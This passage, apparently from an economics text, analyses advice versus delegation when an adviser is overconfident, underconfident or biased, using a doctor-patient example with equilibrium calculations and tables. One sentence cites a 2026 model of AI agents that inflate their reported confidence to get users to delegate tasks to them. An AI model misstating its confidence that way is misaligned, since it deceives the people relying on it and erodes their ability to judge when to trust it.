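The doctor who is certain of her reading and has no fee again faces a patient with p = 0.6. If the patient believed every figure she gave, truthfully reporting a signal of 0.7 would lead to a treatment of 0.62. She could get the 0.7 she wants by claiming to have seen 0.83. With a signal of 0.9, she would want a treatment of 0.9, but even a claim of 1 would lead to only 0.8. Doctors who had seen anything above 0.8 would therefore all claim 1, and the patient could no longer tell them apart.

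As in the benchmark, exact figures therefore lose their credibility and the doctor can report only which interval contains her signal. The same indifference condition as before fixes the signal a at which two neighbouring intervals meet. The patient responds to each message with p times the midpoint of its interval, plus (1 − p)/2. Substituting these into the indifference condition and rearranging gives the difference in length between the two intervals:

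upper interval − lower interval = 4(c − p)(a − σ̂)/p

If c equals p, there is no agreement type and the difference is 4b/p, which equals the benchmark's 4b when p = 1.

For an overconfident adviser, c − p is positive. The formula then makes the upper interval longer when a is above σ̂ and the lower one longer when a is below it, so intervals lengthen with distance from the agreement type. With c = 1, p = 0.6 and no fee, the top message covers every signal from 0.61 to 1. The next covers 0.53 to 0.61, the one after that is about 0.02 wide, and infinitely many shorter intervals follow, approaching 1/2. The messages below 1/2 mirror these. A patient who is told that the knee needs a great deal of surgery therefore learns little about how much, but would learn the amount quite precisely from a middling report.

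However, the doctor rarely uses the precise messages, because 77% of signals in this example fall in the two outermost intervals. If the patient's trust falls to p = 0.1 while the doctor remains certain, that share rises to 97%, and the doctor almost always says just "more than average" or "less than average". Kawamura's 2013 discussion paper proves that advice converges to these two messages as p approaches zero. It also proves that whenever c is at least p, both people do better in an equilibrium with more messages, so both want the doctor to use as many messages as can be credible.

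### Why underconfident advisers moderate

Underconfident experts may be as common as overconfident ones in some fields. Kawamura cites research in which physicians were more likely to be underconfident than overconfident about their diagnoses. If a patient trusts such a doctor's judgment more than the doctor does, the doctor will think the patient reacts too strongly to what she says and will want to tone it down.

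In Kawamura's main example, which has no preference bias, a patient thinks the signal is always right (p = 1), while the doctor thinks it has a 55% chance of being right (c = 0.55). After a signal of 0.9, the patient would choose 0.9 but the doctor wants 0.72, so she would report 0.72 to a patient who took her literally. Because c − p is now negative, the interval formula works in reverse, and intervals get shorter farther from 1/2. At most three messages are possible. The doctor says "low" if her signal is below 1/12, "high" if it is above 11/12, and "I'm not sure" otherwise. The two extreme messages are precise, but she uses them for only a sixth of her signals.

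The doctor can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the knee needs more treatment than average. She says yes above 1/2 and no below it. With only two messages, she cannot give a weaker yes, and the opposite answer would move the patient to the wrong side of 1/2. An overconfident doctor also answers truthfully, because she has no way to make her yes stronger. If the doctor has no preference bias, this two-message equilibrium exists for all values of c and p. After hearing the answer, the patient still chooses how much treatment to have, in this example 0.25 or 0.75.

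The patient's expected loss is 0.0208 with the two messages, 0.0483 with the three, and 0.0833 with no advice. Removing the option to say "I'm not sure" cuts the loss by more than half. This result depends on severe underconfidence, because the middle message is harmful only if the doctor uses it for most of her signals. With c = 0.8, the three messages would divide the scale into parts of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, and the patient would lose 0.0112, about half as much as with a yes-or-no answer.

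The discussion paper says that when c = 0.55, the doctor herself would be better off with three messages, with an expected loss of 0.0444. This appears to be a slip. Recalculating the loss from the model gives 0.0798, slightly worse than the 0.0771 she expects with two messages, so she and the patient both prefer the yes-or-no question.

The doctor and patient come into conflict when the doctor's confidence is lower still. If c falls to 0.4, only the yes-or-no answer is informative. The doctor prefers to say nothing, because she expects a loss of 0.0833 from silence and 0.0958 from answering. The patient would rather have the answer, since he would lose 0.0208 with it and 0.0833 without it. Kawamura suggests that this could help explain why shy people avoid conversations in which others would value what they know. A constant preference bias does not create this conflict under quadratic loss,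 because the adviser and decision maker rank the equilibria alike however large the bias, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Without preference bias, the change comes at c = p/2. If a doctor thinks her signal deserves less than half the weight the patient gives it, she would rather it had no influence at all. Kawamura also finds that three or more messages become impossible at the same point.

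### Other reasons for extreme or cautious advice

Exaggeration is weak evidence of overconfidence, because advisers who judge their own ability accurately may also have reasons to exaggerate. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) studies forecasters in a winner-take-all contest. A forecast close to everyone else's is unlikely to win outright, and in equilibrium the forecasts differ from one another by more than the forecasters' information justifies. Similarly, a cautious adviser may not be underconfident. Kawamura notes that an adviser who wants to look competent may also stay close to what people already expected.

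An adviser may also misstate her confidence directly. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models AI agents that can report high confidence to get a user to delegate a task to them, at the risk of losing the user's trust if they then fail. Such an agent knows its report is inflated, whereas Kawamura's overconfident doctor believes in her signal and would act on it fully if the knee were her own. Proof that she had nothing to gain from the patient's choice would therefore not make her reports less extreme.

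### Overconfidence in an adviser with a preference bias

If the adviser has no preference bias, disagreement over her reliability can only reduce what she conveys, but if she has one, disagreement can increase it. Suppose an overconfident doctor also earns a fee for surgery and sees a low signal. She is tempted to overstate it because of the fee, and to understate it because she thinks the patient will not cut back treatment enough. These temptations partly cancel, so she can be more truthful about low signals than an equally well-paid doctor who agrees with the patient about her reliability. With high signals, both the fee and her overconfidence lead her to overstate, but even the doctor who agrees with the patient gives the same report for many high signals.

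Kawamura derives the effect from the equilibrium with two messages, which the doctor separates at the signal

1/2 − 2b/(2c − p)

A patient who can hear only two messages would like the signals divided at 1/2. A positive bias moves the division down, and a higher c moves it back up. The doctor can convey something as long as the dividing signal stays above 0, which requires b to be less than (2c − p)/4. If p = 0.8, a doctor with c = 0.8 can be informative for any bias below 0.2, and one with c = 1 for any bias below 0.3. Mild underconfidence lowers the limit, which reaches zero at c = p/2. As c falls further, the limit rises again, because a doctor that unsure of herself wants to understate high signals strongly enough to offset the fee.

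Kawamura also proves that if a biased doctor who agrees with the patient about her reliability can convey anything, a slightly overconfident doctor with the same bias gives the patient a lower expected loss. The following table gives the losses for p = 0.8 and b = 0.1, using the most informative equilibrium in each row. These are in addition to the 0.03 that a patient would lose on average even after seeing the signal, because the signal may be worthless.

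| Doctor's confidence c | Signals that separate the messages | Added loss with advice | Added loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 and 0.31 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.38, 0.15, 0.06 and so on towards 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

As the doctor's confidence rises from 0.8 to 1, the loss from coarse advice falls by more than 40%, even though neither the quality of the signal nor the patient's trust in it has changed.

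The proof covers only slight overconfidence, and with a small bias the effect reverses once overconfidence is large enough. If b is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the added loss falls from 0.0053 at c = 0.8 to about 0.0027 at c = 0.88, then rises to 0.0037 at c = 1. A patient can benefit from this only by knowing roughly how much the fee influences the doctor and how much she overrates her scans. Kawamura suggests the effect may help explain why overconfident experts stay in business, but he offers no evidence that clients choose them for this reason.

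### When to take the advice and when to hand over the decision

The last column of the table shows that overconfidence has the opposite effect under delegation. When the doctor decides, nobody discounts her signal, so her overconfidence directly affects the treatment, and it no longer makes her more truthful.

The comparison, which is a new calculation, is simplest without a preference bias. By the patient's reckoning, an overconfident doctor who decides for herself moves the treatment too far from 1/2 by (c − p)(σ − 1/2). The average square of σ − 1/2 is 1/12, so delegation adds a loss of

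(c − p)²/12

Under advice, the patient weighs the message correctly but does not know exactly where in the interval the signal lies. The added loss is p² times the variance of the signal that remains after the message. In the most informative equilibrium, the intervals on each side of 1/2 shrink by a constant factor from one to the next. An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the remaining variance, and adding up all the contributions gives a loss of

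p²(k − 1)/(12(4k − 1)), where k = c/p

Seeing the signal would reduce the patient's expected loss by p²/12 compared with having no information. Advice therefore wastes a share (k − 1)/(4k − 1) of the signal's value, and delegation wastes a share (k − 1)². The two shares are equal when (k − 1)(4k − 1) = 1, which gives k = 1.25, so the patient should delegate to an overconfident doctor only if c is less than 1.25p.

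| c | p | k | Added loss with advice | Added loss with delegation | Added loss if the patient ignores the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.0019 | 0.0008 | 0.0533 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0533 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.0035 | 0.0133 | 0.0300 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.0021 | 0.0208 | 0.0133 |

A doctor who thinks she is right 90% of the time should make the decision herself if the patient thinks she is right 80% of the time. If she is certain and the patient thinks 60%, the patient loses almost four times as much by letting her decide as by taking her advice. In the last row, the doctor is so overconfident that letting her decide is worse for the patient than never consulting her. This happens whenever her estimate of her own accuracy (c) is more than twice the patient's estimate of it (p).

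This fits Dessein's rule that a decision maker should delegate unless the conflict is too large, but advice is a much better alternative to delegation here than it was with a pure preference bias. In that case, advice was already worthless by the time the conflict was large enough for the decision maker to prefer keeping the decision. With pure overconfidence, advice becomes better than delegation while both still preserve fifteen-sixteenths of the signal's value, and the best available advice never loses more than a quarter of that value.

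Preference bias and overconfidence create conflict at different signals. A constant preference bias tempts the adviser to shift every report in the same direction, and if the bias is large, she cannot credibly give even a yes-or-no answer. Overconfidence creates no conflict when the signal is 1/2, and it never tempts her to claim that a high signal is low. Under delegation, overconfidence does most of its harm at extreme signals, where she moves the treatment much too far and quadratic loss penalises large errors heavily.

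A modest fee does not change the threshold. Advice and delegation still break even at exactly c = 1.25p as long as there is some signal on which doctor and patient agree, which requires b to be no more than (c − p)/2. This is why the two losses were equal in the last row of the earlier table. With a larger b, the calculation changes, and delegation can remain better than advice at higher values of c.

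The exact figure depends on the doctor and patient using the most informative set of messages. If they use only "yes" and "no", advice always wastes a quarter of the signal's value, and delegation is better up to c = 1.5p. The calculation also assumes that the doctor slants her reports when it suits her. A sincere overconfident doctor would report the signal, and a patient who knew p could discount it and lose nothing. These are also losses as the patient sees them. The doctor thinks delegation would add no error beyond what the scan leaves uncertain, and she is right if her estimate of the scan is correct.

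Delegation works better over a wider range when the doctor is underconfident. If she has no preference bias, the patient does better by delegating whenever c is above p/2. In Kawamura's example with c = 0.55 and p = 1, the patient's expected loss is 0.0169 under the doctor's timid decisions and 0.0208 under her best advice. With c = 0.4, the loss from delegating is 0.03, and the yes-or-no question is better. Even then, delegating is better than ignoring her, because she moves the treatment in the right direction, though not far enough.

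Advice can beat delegation even when the expert is not overconfident. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who chooses what to learn as well as what to say. If he has the authority to decide, he learns which decision he would prefer. If he can only advise, he may look for information that is equally useful to him and the decision maker, who would discount anything else.

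### How confident the person who decides should be

If a doctor has a constant preference bias, delegating to her adds b² + (c − p)²/12 to the patient's loss, which is lowest when c equals p. A patient who plans to hand over the decision should therefore look for a doctor who is realistic about how reliable her scans are, even though a somewhat overconfident one would give better advice.

Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, shows when this preference for realism holds. An organisation picks an employee to make a decision using private information, and can choose how much confidence the employee has in that information. In one version of the model, the information is either exactly right or pure noise, like the doctor's scan. The paper proves that a well-calibrated employee is best if and only if the expected conflict of interest is the same after every signal. Misplaced confidence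 cannot remove a constant bias, and it makes the employee's decisions respond wrongly to the evidence.

Overconfidence helps if the expert would otherwise respond too little to her information. Suppose a doctor is attached to the standard treatment of 1/2 and, even knowing all the facts, would depart from it only two-thirds as far as the patient wants. If her scans are right 60% of the time and she knows it, the patient wants her to move the treatment by 0.6 for each unit by which the scan result differs from 1/2, but she moves it by two-thirds of 0.6, or 0.4. A doctor with the same attachment who wrongly believes these scans are right 90% of the time moves it by two-thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, which is what the patient wants.

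The same reasoning can favour underconfidence. Espitia gives the example of a nuclear plant's risk manager who agrees with the director about precautions when danger is high but would relax them too far when it is low. A manager who trusted the reassuring signals less would relax precautions less. In the opposite example, a chief executive worries that a middle manager will be too reluctant to give low rewards to a subordinate who has performed badly. More faith in the performance data would make the manager act on it.

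Payments have a different role in this model. Espitia finds that the organisation should use the employee's confidence to correct how decisions vary with the evidence, and payments to reduce the average bias, provided the average conflict is not too large. The organisation then pays the same amount for every decision the employee is supposed to take. All this assumes the organisation can accurately observe candidates' confidence and preferences and has a wide enough range of candidates. An employer who mistook a realistic doctor for a timid one and hired an overconfident replacement would get decisions that respond too strongly to every scan.

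## Who should decide when the disagreement is about beliefs

The comparisons of advice and delegation so far took the doctor's evidence as given, and on that assumption the source of the disagreement hardly matters. If the doctor always has a signal and the patient agrees with her about how reliable it is, the messages she can credibly send and the error she would make if she decided depend only on the interim bias B. Dessein's advice to delegate when the conflict is small therefore applies to both the salaried doctor who believes in surgery and the doctor who earns a fee for it.

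The two doctors differ once they have to look for the evidence, because how much they gain from finding it depends on who has the right to decide.

### Initiative and complacency

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving an agent more authority increases the agent's initiative but reduces the principal's control. The principal is the decision maker, and the agent works or decides on the principal's behalf. Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A patient may have the formal right to choose a treatment but know too little to do anything except follow the doctor. By their argument about initiative, the doctor has less reason to investigate if the patient may overrule her.

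Che and Kartik accept this effect but identify another that works against it. A doctor with authority can act as she likes whether or not she has evidence. Because lacking evidence hurts her less, she becomes complacent about gathering it. The next table shows both effects for a signal that everyone can see, with both variances equal to 1. The numbers here and below are new calculations unless a source is named.

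| Doctor | Who decides | Doctor's expected loss without a signal | With a signal | Gain from a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in surgery (μ = 1, b = 0) | Patient | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Believes in surgery (μ = 1, b = 0) | Doctor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Earns a fee (μ = 0, b = 0.5) | Patient | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Earns a fee (μ = 0, b = 0.5) | Doctor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Authority reduces the salaried doctor's loss by 0.25 when she has a signal and by 1 when she has none. Her gain from finding a signal therefore falls by 0.75, which is exactly the persuasion motive from the earlier model. Authority reduces the fee-earning doctor's loss by 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't affect how hard she searches. In general, authority reduces a doctor's loss by B² when she has a signal and by (μ + b)² when she has none. These reductions are equal if she has only a preference bias, but if she has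 only a difference of opinion, the reduction is always larger without a signal.

Aghion and Tirole's model has no such complacency because, as Che and Kartik point out, its principal and agent agree to do nothing when neither has any information, so it makes no difference who has authority over an uninformed decision. This assumption is reasonable for a firm that won't start a project without a promising report. It is less reasonable for the knee patient, who needs some treatment even if the scan shows nothing useful.

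If the doctor's disutility of effort is again e², delegation cuts the salaried doctor's chance of finding a signal from 0.625 to 0.25 and raises the patient's expected loss from 0.69 to 1.69. Slightly more than half of the increase would occur even if the doctor searched as hard as before, because she treats according to her own opinion. The rest comes from the reduced search. With the fee-earning doctor, the patient's loss rises from 0.875 to 1.125, entirely because the doctor chooses too much surgery.

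These losses assume that the patient's opinion of surgery is correct. If the salaried doctor's opinion is correct instead, the patient's expected loss is 1.22 when the patient decides and 0.875 when the doctor decides, even though the doctor searches less when she decides. Each of them can therefore sincerely want to decide. A hospital with no opinion about surgery would still have a reason to let the patient decide, because the doctor then searches harder. It should let the doctor decide only if it thinks there is at least a 74% chance that her opinion is right and the patient's is wrong. There is no comparable dispute about the fee-earner, because she and the patient agree on how much loss her bias will cause.

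### A patient who can also search

To compare their model more directly with Aghion and Tirole's, Che and Kartik let both people look for evidence at the same time. If either finds the signal, both see it. Each person's effort makes the other's less useful, since a second discovery adds nothing.

Suppose the patient and the doctor have the same search costs. When the patient decides, the salaried doctor finds the signal with probability 5/9 and the patient with probability 1/9. Delegating the decision to the doctor swaps these probabilities, because the patient now fears that the doctor will choose too much surgery and has to find evidence to persuade her, while the doctor has less reason to search. Including the cost of the patient's own search, the patient loses 0.71 by keeping the decision and 1.55 by delegating it.

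The fee-earning doctor and the patient each find the signal with probability 0.2, whoever decides. The patient loses 0.86 by keeping the decision and 1.11 by delegating it to the doctor. The extra loss of 0.25, or b², comes from letting the doctor shift every decision by b.

Che and Kartik prove that when evidence is public, the patient should keep authority whether the doctor differs in opinion or in preference. With a difference of opinion, keeping authority makes the doctor work harder, lets the patient work less, and gives the patient control of the final choice. With a difference of preference, control of the final choice is the only benefit. The proof assumes that the patient cannot pay for effort, that all priors are equally firm, and that either the patient or the doctor has complete authority.

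### Authority that depends on having evidence

An arrangement between these extremes would let the doctor decide only if she has a signal. Otherwise the patient would decide, and would choose 0. This removes the complacency effect and leaves the initiative effect. The salaried doctor's gain from a signal rises to 1.5, more than under either full authority or none, and the fee-earner's rises to 0.75.

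However, the patient still does better by keeping the decision altogether, because the extra signals do not make up for the way the doctors use them. With the salaried doctor, the expected loss is 0.81 under the mixed arrangement and 0.69 under advice. With the fee-earner, the losses are 0.91 and 0.875, respectively.

That result depends on how strongly effort responds to the doctor's gain. A search cost of e² makes effort proportional to the gain. If effort were the square of the gain, the fee-earner would find a signal with probability 0.25 under advice and 0.56 under the mixed arrangement, and the patient's loss would fall slightly, from 0.875 to 0.859. For a small preference bias, the mixed arrangement is better only if effort rises more than in proportion to the gain. Aghion and Tirole's trade-off can therefore favour delegation, but in this model only if there is agreement about what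 to do without evidence and the doctor responds strongly to having authority.

Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2024), in *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, study a different partial arrangement. An expert with a preference bias learns gradually from two sources before deciding, and the principal can stop the learning and take the decision back. They find that this right helps the principal when the two people's preferences are far enough apart, but can do harm when they are closer. In the knee example, a patient with this right could interrupt a doctor who kept ordering scans in the hope that one would justify surgery, but might also cut short an investigation that was serving the patient well.

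### When the doctor can hide what she finds

If only the doctor sees the signal, delegating the decision to her also removes her motive to avoid suspicion. But a patient who keeps the decision loses any evidence the doctor hides. Che and Kartik do not say which arrangement is better with a given doctor.

They do reach a clear answer if the patient can also choose the doctor. A patient who plans to delegate should choose a like-minded doctor, and with that doctor it makes no difference who decides. But a patient who keeps the decision does even better with a doctor whose opinion is slightly different, so keeping the decision and choosing that doctor is better than delegating to anyone.

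Dessein compares delegation with cheap talk, while Che and Kartik compare it with verifiable disclosure, so this conclusion does not contradict his. The difference matters most when the disagreement is small. If a doctor's chance of having a signal is fixed, halving a small interim bias cuts the patient's loss from hidden evidence to about an eighth, and the loss from letting the doctor act on a signal to a quarter. In the uniform-quadratic example, it only halves the loss from cheap talk. So for small disagreements, delegation is better than unverifiable advice but worse than advice the patient can check, for example by asking to see the scan.

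### A delegate who is less sure than the patient

In Che and Kartik's model, a patient who delegates the decision does best with a like-minded doctor, because everyone's prior has the same variance. A doctor who decides for herself gains from information only by reducing her own uncertainty, and that gain is the same whatever her prior mean. An unusual opinion therefore makes her decisions worse for the patient without leading her to put more effort into gathering information.

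Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, reach a different conclusion in a model where the agent chooses what to learn as well as how much. One of several possible actions is right, and choosing it is worth 1 to both the principal and the agent. The agent can design any test, but only the agent pays for it. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in the agent's *entropy*, a standard measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is.

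Suppose the knee needs either surgery or exercises, and the patient thinks there is an 80% chance that surgery is better. The table below applies Ilinov and colleagues' formulas to five doctors, with λ at about 0.62. The last column uses the patient's 80% prior.

| Doctor's probability that surgery is better | Chooses surgery when it is better | Chooses exercises when they are better | Right overall |
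|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 99% | 21% | 83% |
| 67% | 94% | 63% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 33% | 63% | 94% | 69% |

The doctor at 90% is so sure surgery is right that she doesn't test. The like-minded doctor at 80% tests mainly to confirm that surgery is right, and she identifies only about a fifth of the patients who would do better with exercises. The patient would like her to investigate further, but the burden of doing so falls on her. A doctor at 67% has more to learn from testing and identifies nearly two-thirds of the patients who would do better with exercises, though she also wrongly favors exercises a little more often.

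Less certainty helps only up to a point. The doctor at 50% learns most, but she puts equal effort into detecting both possibilities. The patient thinks one is four times as likely as the other, so she is no better for the patient than the like-minded doctor. The doctor at 33% thinks the other possibility is more likely, and the patient would do better to have surgery without consulting her.

Ilinov and colleagues prove that the best delegate's odds are the square root of the principal's odds. Here the patient's odds are 4 to 1, so the best delegate's are 2 to 1. The rule doesn't depend on λ, so the patient need not know how hard it is to learn more. When learning more is very hard, this delegate will learn nothing and choose the treatment the patient already favoured.

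The same rule applies to more than two options. If the patient gives three treatments odds of 9 to 4 to 1, the best doctor gives them odds of 3 to 2 to 1. If information is equally hard for both to get, a doctor who shares the patient's odds would never choose the third treatment, but the best doctor sometimes would. Ilinov and colleagues show that forbidding the doctor to choose the favourite cannot help the patient, because the favourite is the treatment most likely to be right. This holds even though the ban would also make her look harder at the others.

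In this model, a difference of opinion has no advantage over a difference of preference. A doctor who shares the patient's prior but has a suitable liking for exercises would learn and choose exactly as a doctor who doubts surgery would. How much the doctor gains from information depends on how close the decision is for her, and either a doubt about surgery or a reason to prefer exercises makes it closer.

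A less certain doctor can also be useful when treatment comes in degrees. In Che and Kartik's model with public evidence, a doctor might share the patient's prior mean of 0 but have a prior variance of 2, while the patient's is 1. If effort costs e² and the doctor decides, the patient's expected loss is 0.70, compared with 0.875 for a like-minded doctor. She even searches slightly harder when she has authority, because she and the patient would both choose 0 without a signal, so authority gives her no reason to become complacent. But the patient still does slightly better by keeping the decision, with a loss of 0.69, because the doctor moves the treatment further in response to a signal than the patient would like.

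### Why a recommendation can be as good as a decision

Ilinov and colleagues also show that the patient does just as well when the best doctor recommends a treatment as when that doctor chooses it. If the doctor at 67% recommends surgery, the patient's probability that surgery is better rises from 80% to 91%. If the doctor recommends exercises, it falls to 29%. The patient therefore follows either recommendation. The doctor can foresee this, so she learns exactly what she would have learned if she had the authority to choose.

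If the doctor were at 33% instead, the patient would overrule her when she recommended exercises after the tests in the table, because the patient would still think there was a 62% chance that surgery was better. The doctor would have to take this into account when choosing what to test.

The result depends on each treatment being either right or wrong. As with the yes-or-no decisions in *Accept or Reject*, a patient who slightly disagrees with the doctor cannot choose a slightly different treatment. If treatments varied by degree, the patient would adjust each recommendation, and the doctor would start to exaggerate. Ilinov and colleagues add that advice, unlike delegation, carries the risk of a self-fulfilling expectation. If the patient expects empty recommendations and ignores them, the doctor has no reason to learn anything, so the recommendations are empty.

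A related condition applies when the agent already has information. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) models a principal who designs an algorithm whose prediction everyone can see. She then either acts on the prediction or delegates a yes-or-no decision to an agent who has private information and possibly different aims. Xu finds that delegation is optimal exactly when the principal would have made the same decision as the agent had she seen the agent's information. The principal may also do better with an algorithm that is less informative than the best one available.

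### A delegate who is more sure than the decision maker

The advice to choose a less certain delegate applies when the delegate does the learning. When the delegate has to consult someone else, a more certain delegate can be better. *Reputation, Cheap Talk and Delegation* (Sanyal and Sengupta, 2005) describes a village considering whether to drill a communal well. The farmers would share the costs and benefits equally but disagree about how likely they are to find water. One of them has to consult a hydrologist and then decide for the village. Some hydrologists are quacks who know nothing, and all of them care about being hired again.

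People find out whether the hydrologist was right only if the village drills, so a quack is tempted to advise against drilling. To offset this temptation, the farmer always rehires the hydrologist after a successful well, never after a dry one, and only sometimes after a recommendation not to drill. In the informative equilibrium, a quack recommends drilling exactly as often as the farmer expects a competent hydrologist to recommend it, because otherwise the recommendation itself would be evidence of quackery. A quack therefore recommends drilling more often to a farmer whose prior is more optimistic.

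Suppose a well is worth 1 if there is water and costs 1 if there isn't, and that competent hydrologists are right 80% of the time. If all hydrologists were competent, farmers who put the chance of water anywhere between 20% and 80% would benefit from consulting one. If half were quacks, only farmers who put it between 33% and 67% would benefit. The others are too confident for such unreliable advice to change their decision.

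A farmer who puts the chance at 60% would drill without advice. She expects a competent hydrologist to give the same advice to any farmer who would follow it, but she would like a quack to recommend drilling as often as possible. She should therefore send the most optimistic farmer who would still follow either recommendation, the one at 67%. A farmer at 40% should send the most pessimistic one, at 33%. Sanyal and Sengupta show that only these two extreme types are worth choosing, and that a delegate is always more extreme than the person who delegates. In this example, delegating is only slightly better than consulting the hydrologist directly. The farmer at 60% expects a payoff of 0.200 without advice, 0.256 if she consults the hydrologist herself and 0.260 if she sends the farmer at 67%.

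They also find that raising the cost of acting can make action more likely. If the cost of a dry well rises from 1 to 1.2, only a more optimistic farmer, at up to 71%, will still follow either recommendation. The farmer at 60% now sends the more optimistic farmer, and the chance that a quack recommends drilling rises from 60% to 63%.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

| Where the evidence comes from | Who should decide | Best adviser or delegate |
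|---|---|---|
| The doctor already has it and the patient cannot check what she says | The doctor, if the disagreement is small | Like-minded |
| The doctor may already have it and can hide it but not fake it | The patient, at least if the disagreement is small | Like-minded |
| The doctor finds it through effort and everyone sees it | The patient | One with a very different opinion |
| The doctor finds it through effort and can hide it | The patient, if free to choose the doctor | One with a somewhat different opinion |
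| The doctor chooses what to learn, and treatments are right or wrong | Either | One who leans the same way but is less sure |
| A separate expert, possibly a quack, supplies it | A delegate | One who leans the same way but is more sure |

The case for the patient keeping the decision is strongest when the doctor has to work to find the evidence, the patient can inspect it, and the two would choose differently without it. A patient who cannot verify anything the doctor says loses the main advantage of keeping it. If the choice is between two treatments and the doctor's views are close to the patient's, it may not matter which of them formally decides.

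To use any of these results, the patient also has to know what the doctor believes. In the example with two treatments, a patient who wants a doctor at 67% but gets one at 33% would do better with no doctor. Ilinov and colleagues acknowledge that candidates may misrepresent their views and may also draw conclusions from being chosen. A doctor who learns that the patient picked her for her doubts about surgery might start to question those doubts.

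## Errors that the adviser or the decision maker has not recognised

In the models so far, the doctor and the patient both know how they differ. In practice, one or both often don't. An overconfident doctor may not realise she is overconfident, and a patient may never ask how the hospital pays the doctor.

Two of the earlier doctors show how much this matters. One observes the right treatment θ exactly but wants 0.1 more because of a fee (b = 0.1). The other has no fee but is certain that her scans are right, when they are right only 60% of the time (c = 1, p = 0.6). Kawamura left open whether the doctor or the patient is right about the scans, but here 60% is the true figure, so the overconfident doctor is making an error.

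The table shows how the patient's expected loss depends on who is aware of the difference. A person can be aware of it without accepting the other's view. The numbers here and below are new calculations unless a source is named.

| Who is aware | Fee: advice | Fee: delegation | Overconfidence: advice | Overconfidence: delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.0133 |
| Only the patient | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0133 |
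| Only the doctor | 0.010 | 0.010 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Neither | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |

For the overconfident doctor, the losses add to the 0.053 that a patient would lose even after making the best use of the scan.

The first row repeats the earlier results, in which the doctor slants her reports and can convey only coarse messages. In the second row, she recommends what she would do herself. The fee-earning doctor recommends θ + 0.1, and the patient subtracts 0.1. The overconfident doctor recommends whatever the scan shows, and the patient moves that figure 40% of the way towards 1/2, so that 0.9 becomes 0.74. Either correction recovers all the useful information in the recommendation. A patient who has delegated the decision can't make the correction, so the loss from delegation is the same as before.

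A doctor can be unaware of her own preference bias if years of fees have shaped her idea of normal treatment. Or she may know about the fee but wrongly assume that the patient doesn't. In both cases she recommends θ + 0.1.

If only the doctor knows about the fee, the patient follows the inflated recommendation and loses as much as if the doctor made the decision. A doctor can't be knowingly overconfident in the same way, because once she accepts that her scans are right 60% of the time, she no longer treats them as certain. If she still made recommendations as though they were certain, she would need some other motive, which would be a difference of preference. When neither person knows about the problem, the patient follows the recommendation, so it makes no difference who formally decides.

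The same correction works for the salaried doctor who believes in surgery. With μ = 1 and both variances equal to 1, she recommends 0.5 more than the patient would choose if they saw the signal. A patient who knows this can subtract 0.5 and lose nothing, while one who follows her recommendation unchanged loses 0.25.

### When the adviser responds to the correction

The patient's correction works equally well whether the doctor is influenced by the fee or overconfident, provided she does not respond to it. If the doctor who earns the fee discovers that her patients subtract 0.1, she starts recommending θ + 0.2, and patients who still subtract 0.1 lose 0.01 again.

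The overconfident doctor also exaggerates once she learns that her patients correct her advice, even though she wants only what is best for them. If they keep correcting as before, their loss rises from zero to 0.0048. It stays below the full 0.0133 because she cannot recommend less than 0 or more than 1.

Whether the adviser is sincere thus matters more here than whether she is selfish. A selfish adviser does no harm if she expects the patient to follow her advice and the patient corrects for her bias without telling her, whereas a well-meaning adviser does some harm if she tries to get round the correction. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) makes a related point about advisers who exaggerate to credulous people. An adviser can exaggerate in this way even when nobody in the audience is credulous, as long as she thinks that somebody might be.

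If everyone learns of the problem, the patient moves from the last row of the table to the first. The loss from the overconfident doctor's advice then falls from 0.0133 to 0.0035, but the loss from the fee-earner's advice triples, from 0.010 to 0.031. A patient who follows advice blindly has in effect delegated the decision, which is better than strategic advice when the fee is small but worse when the doctor is this overconfident. In both cases the patient would do best to know about the problem without the doctor finding out, but this may be hard to keep secret over many visits.

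### What the patient needs to make the correction

A patient can undo an adviser's bias only if the recommendation is detailed enough. Suppose the only choice is between surgery and exercises, and surgery is better when θ is above 0.5. A sincere fee-earner recommends surgery whenever θ is above 0.4. A sixth of the patients she sends to surgery would do better with exercises, but a patient who knows all this still can't tell whether he is one of them. The average θ among all the patients she sends to surgery is 0.7, so he does best to follow the recommendation.

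The same can happen with overconfidence. If surgery is worthwhile only when θ is above 0.7, the doctor who trusts her scans completely recommends it whenever the scan shows more than 0.7. A patient who saw the scan would want it to show at least 0.83, so he would reject 44% of her recommendations. But without seeing the scan, he expects θ to be 0.71 when she recommends surgery, so he has it.

Coarse advice can also make delegation the better choice when treatment comes in degrees. If the sincere fee-earner says only whether she would give more or less than half the full treatment, a patient who knows about the fee still loses 0.023, more than twice the loss from letting her decide.

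The patient also has to know the size of the bias. Suppose sincere doctors have biases that average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the patient knows nothing else about his own doctor. Subtracting 0.1 from the advice leaves an expected loss of 0.0025, the variance of the biases, compared with 0.0125 under delegation. The patient can do slightly better than 0.0025 by also using what he knows about θ, but he cannot correct for the difference between his own doctor's bias and the average.

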